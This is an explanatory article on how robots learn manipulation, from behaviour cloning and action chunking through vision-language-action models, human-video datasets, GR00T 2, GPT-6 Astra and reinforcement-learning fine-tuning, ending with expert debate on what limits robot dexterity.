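The loss doesn't depend on whether the robot completes the task. Developers may check outcomes to discard failed recordings, but the training itself doesn't require that check, or require the robot to succeed by chance first. Understanding AI describes a simulated experiment from 2017 in which a robot hand had to hammer a nail. When rewarded only for success, the hand never learned. With shaped rewards, it learned after 50 hours of training but used an awkward grip. When the researchers added 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and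 with better technique.

The main weakness of learning from demonstrations is that small errors compound. Demonstrations mostly show what to do when things are going well, so a policy that drifts off course soon reaches situations it has no examples of. Suppose a policy makes 500 decisions in ten seconds and gets one in a thousand badly wrong. If it recovered from each mistake at once, it would average 0.5 bad actions per attempt. If it never recovers after its first mistake, 39% of attempts go wrong and the average rises to about 107. For a small error rate ε and T decisions, the average number of bad actions is εT with immediate recovery and roughly εT²/2 with none. Without recovery, a task that is twice as long therefore has about four times as many bad actions.

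One remedy is to predict several actions at once, which researchers call action chunking. If the policy commits to a full second of movement each time, it makes 10 decisions instead of 500. At the same error rate per decision, only 1% of attempts would go wrong. That estimate is optimistic, because a whole second of movement is harder to predict than a single action, and the robot can't react to surprises until the second is over. A Stanford-led team, which built the two-armed robot system ALOHA, tested action chunking in simulation in 2023. The average success rate was 1% when the policy predicted one action at a time and 44% when it predicted 100.

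Squared error causes a different problem when people do the same thing in different ways. If half the demonstrators steer left around a bottle and half steer right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes straight into the bottle. Diffusion policies, also from 2023, avoid this. During training, the computer adds random noise to recorded actions and the network learns to remove it. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps. It ends up on the left or right depending on the starting noise, and rarely in the middle.

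A person can also supply the missing examples. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the policy acts, an expert provides the right action for each situation it gets into, and the policy trains on those examples as well. The training data then include situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The human corrections that helped robots learn a task in an hour or two served the same purpose.

### From RT-1 to π0

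With these methods, a few demonstrations were often enough for one narrow task. The ALOHA team reported success rates of 80–90% on tasks such as slotting in a battery, after ten minutes of demonstrations per task. But a policy trained this way works for only one task in one place. Researchers pooled far more recordings to train robots that could follow many instructions. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and is the source of most of the figures below.

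| Year | Model or dataset | Demonstrations | Robots and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | RT-1, Google | About 130,000 | 13 robots, more than 700 tasks |
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment, many laboratories | More than 1 million | 22 kinds of robot |
| 2024 | DROID, many laboratories | About 76,000, or 350 hours | Hundreds of scenes |
| 2024 | OpenVLA, open-source model | About 970,000 | Taken from Open X-Embodiment |
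| 2024 | π0, Physical Intelligence | About 10,000 hours | 7 kinds of robot, 68 tasks |

Google took 17 months to collect RT-1's demonstrations, or about 20 per robot per day. In Google's tests, the model carried out 97% of the instructions it had trained on and 76% of new ones. Many of the new instructions recombined familiar actions and objects, so the 76% is weak evidence of how well the model would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

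In 2025, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, trained a model called π0.5 to control robots in unfamiliar homes. The company recorded about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes and combined the recordings with data from other robots and from the web. The robots could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms they had never been in, though far from perfectly.

π0 and OpenVLA are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the approach to Google's RT-2 of 2023. The researchers took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on RT-1's 130,000 demonstrations. It controls a robot in a loop:

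1. One part of the network converts the camera image into lists of numbers, of the same kind that represent words inside a language model.
2. The network processes these together with the instruction, such as "put the cup in the cupboard".
3. It outputs a short series of numbers that specify how the gripper should move, how it should turn and whether it should close.
4. Ordinary control software works out the joint angles and moves the arm. The camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

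RT-2 produced its numbers the way a language model produces words. It divided the range of each movement into 256 levels and picked one. If the range runs from 5 cm left to 5 cm right, each level covers about 0.4 mm, and level 192 means roughly 2.5 cm to the right.

Starting from a language model greatly reduces the amount of robot data needed. RT-2 could move a banana to the number 3 because it had learned about bananas and numbers from the web, and only the movements had to come from demonstrations. But the largest version, which had 55 billion parameters and ran on four chips outside the robot, was slow, issuing only one to three commands a second.

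π0 produces 50 actions at a time with a relative of diffusion called flow matching. Suppose the recorded action is 3 cm to the right and the random starting value is −1. Training shows the network points on the line between −1 and 3, and the network learns to output the direction towards the recorded action, which here is +4. When the robot acts, the policy starts at a random value and follows the predicted direction in ten small steps. For this example, ten steps of 0.4 lead from −1 to 3. The robot can thus receive smooth movements at up to 50 commands a second.

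### Finding cheaper data

Teleoperation requires a robot and a person for every hour of data. If an operator records six useful hours a day, 250 days a year, π0's 10,000 hours would take one person nearly seven years. Potter adds that operators often can't feel the object, which makes delicate work hard to record, and that apparently only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

Equipment used to be a large part of the expense. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* complains about having to guide a heavy $30,000 robot arm by hand. The whole ALOHA system, with two arms that a person moves and two that copy them, cost less than $20,000, and researchers could put it on wheels. The Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI, needs no robot during recording. A person does the task with a hand-held gripper that carries a camera, and a robot with a similar gripper learns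 from the recordings.

Companies have since scaled up data collection. The data supplier Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data within a year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Little of this data is public. The largest openly available set of robot demonstrations contains 3,500 hours, according to an article in Understanding AI. The same article describes a start-up, Shift, that offered to clean any New York apartment for free so it could film its cleaners' hands with cameras in their caps and sell the recordings to robotics companies.

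First-person video is the cheapest of these sources, but it lacks the robot commands that behaviour cloning has to predict. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) published a way to fill them in, along with 50,000 hours of prepared video. They started with about 104,000 hours and discarded stretches where the hands were out of view, the estimated motion jumped or little happened. Four fifths of the final set came from the internet. They converted software estimates of where each hand was into 16 numbers per moment, eight for each hand: three for position, four for orientation and one for how far a gripper would be open.

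They often had to infer the last number from the distance d between thumb and index finger:

openness = (d − closed distance) / (open distance − closed distance),

limited to values between 0 and 1. If the fingers are 2 cm apart when closed and 10 cm when open, a distance of 4 cm gives 0.25. A robot gripper that is a quarter open has the same value, so one network can learn from both.

Their network is a world-action model, which predicts the next stretch of video as well as the actions. Ma and colleagues trained versions on between 100 and 50,000 hours of data, then trained each on the same robot demonstrations and tested them in simulation under unfamiliar conditions. Each tenfold increase in hours raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so going from 5,000 to 50,000 hours should help about as much as going from 500 to 5,000, but it requires ten times as many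 additional hours. Success rose faster when the extra hours included new tasks and scenes.

The researchers tested real robots on four tasks after changing the tablecloth and the lighting. A model trained without the human video succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, and a model trained with it succeeded in 67.5%. The gain was much smaller on new tasks that the robot attempted without further training. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 such tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%.

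NVIDIA reported a similar trend for its earlier model GR00T N1.7, whose average task completion more than doubled as human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Its successor, GR00T 2, came out in November 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026) gives the make-up of its training data:

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First-person human video | 402,730 | 92% |
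| Hand-held grippers | 10,184 | 2% |
| Robot teleoperation | 23,500 | 5% |

In NVIDIA's controlled comparison, more human video raised average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%, as 易玉琴 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*. Progress counts partly finished tasks, so these percentages aren't success rates.

GR00T 2 needs few demonstrations to learn a new task. When NVIDIA tried it on 50 tasks that nobody had demonstrated on that robot, it averaged 40% success with no demonstrations. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five, which took less than three minutes of robot time. Sometimes it was enough to train on people doing the task, with no demonstration on a robot. A robot hand trained this way lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65% of attempts, though it had learned other movements from robot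 data.

Other developers report quick adaptation too. Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 averaged 59% on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to the network. Google DeepMind (2026) says one of its models can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data.

### GPT-6 Astra on a robot

Ted Xiao, then at Google, suggested in 2021 that OpenAI's departure from robotics need not be permanent, since a sufficiently general system might later learn to operate robots. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and within days people were using it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm that cost about $150. Many reports said it did so without robot training.

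Astra controls robots directly in these tests. Earlier language models usually gave instructions such as "pick up the rag" and left the movement to other software, while Astra specifies the positions the gripper should move to. Standard software still turns those positions into joint angles. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

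Nobody trained Astra on those particular tasks, but Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that its general training included first-person human video and teleoperation recordings. If so, Astra resembles a VLA with much more general knowledge, and its skill also comes partly from recorded human behaviour.

Some demonstrations also rely on separately trained skills. In heavily sped-up videos of HomeBody, a system from Caltech and Stanford, Astra directed a humanoid that put away coffee bags and fetched medicine from a drawer. Astra decided what to do but used a library of ready-made movements, according to 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026).

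A larger test shows rapid improvement from a low level. The company XDOF runs two-armed robots through 16 real tasks, 30 times each, and people label every failed grasp and collision. Astra averaged 19.6%. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% two months later and was the first model in the test to tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt. No model had managed the T-shirt in 143 earlier attempts. With about 480 attempts per model, chance can't explain the difference between the two scores.

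In simulation, an agent running Astra succeeded in 74.8% of tasks on an NVIDIA benchmark, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot models (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a comparison by the data company Toloka on a real two-armed robot, in which Astra scored 90% on a test of picking the right object and conventional control software scored 30%. When Astra could choose only from a list of ready-made movements, it scored only 25% on an easier test, so much of its advantage seems to come from planning the movements itself.

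Astra is far too slow for most work. A single decision took 18.56 seconds in one evaluation, and 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) notes that a BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part. Astra once needed four hours and $55 to put a pen in a holder. For now, it may be more useful as a supervisor. When it chose among actions that a VLA proposed, the VLA's success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% with no new training.

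OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024, then dissolved it again in November 2026 and moved the researchers into its general research and product groups. The explanation this time was that general models could now operate robots. Shao also mentions pressure to cut costs. OpenAI still plans to show its own humanoid in 2027.

### Reinforcement learning as a finishing stage

A policy trained only by imitation tends to be slower and less reliable than its human demonstrators, and its training does not distinguish actions that work from those that only look right. Reinforcement learning can correct this once the policy succeeds often enough to receive rewards. Checking whether the task succeeded, which behaviour cloning hardly used, then becomes valuable.

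Physical Intelligence applied this to a VLA in π*0.6, which it presented in November 2025. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then practises while people step in to correct some of its errors and label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these attempts to estimate how long the task will still take, with failure counting as a very long time. The program can then rate each stretch of movement by its advantage:

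advantage = time left before − time spent − time left afterwards.

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the network estimates that it needs another 60 seconds. Five seconds later the estimate is 45. The advantage is 60 − 5 − 45 = 10, so the robot did better than expected. If it had dropped a sleeve and the estimate had risen to 70, the advantage would have been −15.

The policy trains on both good and bad stretches, each labeled as one or the other. During use, the developers always set the label to "good", and the policy produces the kind of movement that had that label in training. As in TD-Gammon, a final result gradually becomes a score for everything that led up to it. Physical Intelligence reported more than twice as many completed tasks per hour and about half as many failures on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry.

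The 96 robots that packed phone boxes also began with demonstrations and then improved through practice. The company MicroAGI now finishes training GR00T 2 with reinforcement learning in a simulator so that a robot arm can swap Ethernet cables. Docca gives no success rate for the cable swaps.

### What robots can reliably do

Late in 2026, robots handle objects reliably when the task is narrow or someone has prepared them for it.

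| Task | Result | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting packages, Ambi Robotics | A few dropped packages an hour | Built for this task, in commercial use |
| Assembling three kinds of toy, GR00T 2 | At least 97 of 100 attempts for each | A reasoning model plans and corrects errors |
| Serving popcorn, GR00T 2 Turbo | 48 of 48 | A smaller version running on the robot |
| Clearing a table, GR00T 2 Turbo | 93% | A smaller version running on the robot |
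| 50 new tasks, GR00T 2 | 95% | Five demonstrations per task |
| 50 new tasks, GR00T 2 | 40% | No demonstrations of the task |
| 16 varied tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% | No training on the task |

Ambi has by far the longest record. Ken Goldberg, who co-founded the company, reports in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that its machines sorted more than 100 million packages in 22 years of combined operating time. That is about one package every seven seconds, or 500 an hour. At that rate, a few drops an hour would mean a success rate above 99%. By contrast, 48 successes out of 48 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%. Le Fil Robotique likewise points out that NVIDIA hasn't shown reliability over thousands of cycles.

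Chores in unfamiliar homes remain much harder, as Figure's test showed.

### What held robots back?

Roboticists disagree about the main obstacle, which Goldberg thinks is data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of in 2025 amounted to about one year. YouTube has some 35,000 years of video, but precise finger movements are hard to recover from it, and simulators model contact unreliably. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to get robots such as Ambi's working now, because every working robot also collects data.

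The trends in human video support Goldberg on the importance of data. The 100,000-year figure is a weaker argument, because it measures how much data language models were trained on, and nobody knows how much a robot needs when it starts from such a model. GR00T 2 learned from about 50 years of recordings, of which fewer than three years came from robots. Goldberg's solution also has a limit, which Deepak Pathak of Skild AI calls a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot has to be fairly capable before anyone will put it to work, and making it that capable takes data.

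Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records none of what they sense. He cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match. On this view, more video won't make a hand dexterous if it can't feel. Astra's results would fit this view, since it succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts with the puzzle piece after succeeding in 19 of 20 with the block.

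However, a person who steers a robot through cameras uses the same hardware, often without a sense of touch either. If that person can do the task without touch, the task doesn't require it. People steering the phone-packing robots usually managed the job, and the trained policy did it better. A change of model also doubled XDOF's scores in two months. Touch may still determine success in tasks that operators can't do well, which seldom appear in datasets collected by teleoperation.

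Levine, who ran Google's grasping experiments and co-founded Physical Intelligence, is sceptical of substitutes for real robot data, such as simulators, human video and hand-held grippers. He argues that a substitute helps only with behaviour that works both in the substitute setting and on the robot. A more capable network is better at distinguishing the two settings, so less of what it learns in one transfers to the other, and hiding the differences withholds information it could use. He therefore wants substitutes to supplement robot data, not replace it.

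One reader objected that a tennis player can get quite good through drills before facing strong opponents, so the question is how much of the real thing a learner needs. Current results are consistent with both human video and robot data being useful. Human video made up 92% of GR00T 2's training data and clearly helped, and a robot could copy the filter-paper task from people alone. But GR00T 2 also used 23,500 hours of teleoperation, and the jump from 2.5% to 67.5% reported by Ma and colleagues came after training on robot demonstrations.

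Vedder thinks robots lack practice. Language models began by imitating text and became reliable at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which now takes up most of their training computation. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path and to practise in simulators that developers build from real scenes, because people can't keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task. π*0.6 supports the idea that practice helps after imitation, since it improved a policy that had started that way. But the policy practised on real robots, so the result doesn't show that practice in simulators would work.

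Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less hopeful about simulation. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of robot experience in 94,200 simulated settings, and its real robot could then put an apple on a plate. The researchers left tight insertions and the handling of cloth, rope and food for future work, though these are among the tasks where homes and factories most need robots to improve.

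Karcini and colleagues argue that the world is full of physical behaviour that robots can't yet learn from, and they name four missing tools. Three would label actions in video, translate human movements to robot bodies, and predict physical consequences. The fourth, the only one that concerns verification, would judge from video and language how far a task has progressed and whether it succeeded.
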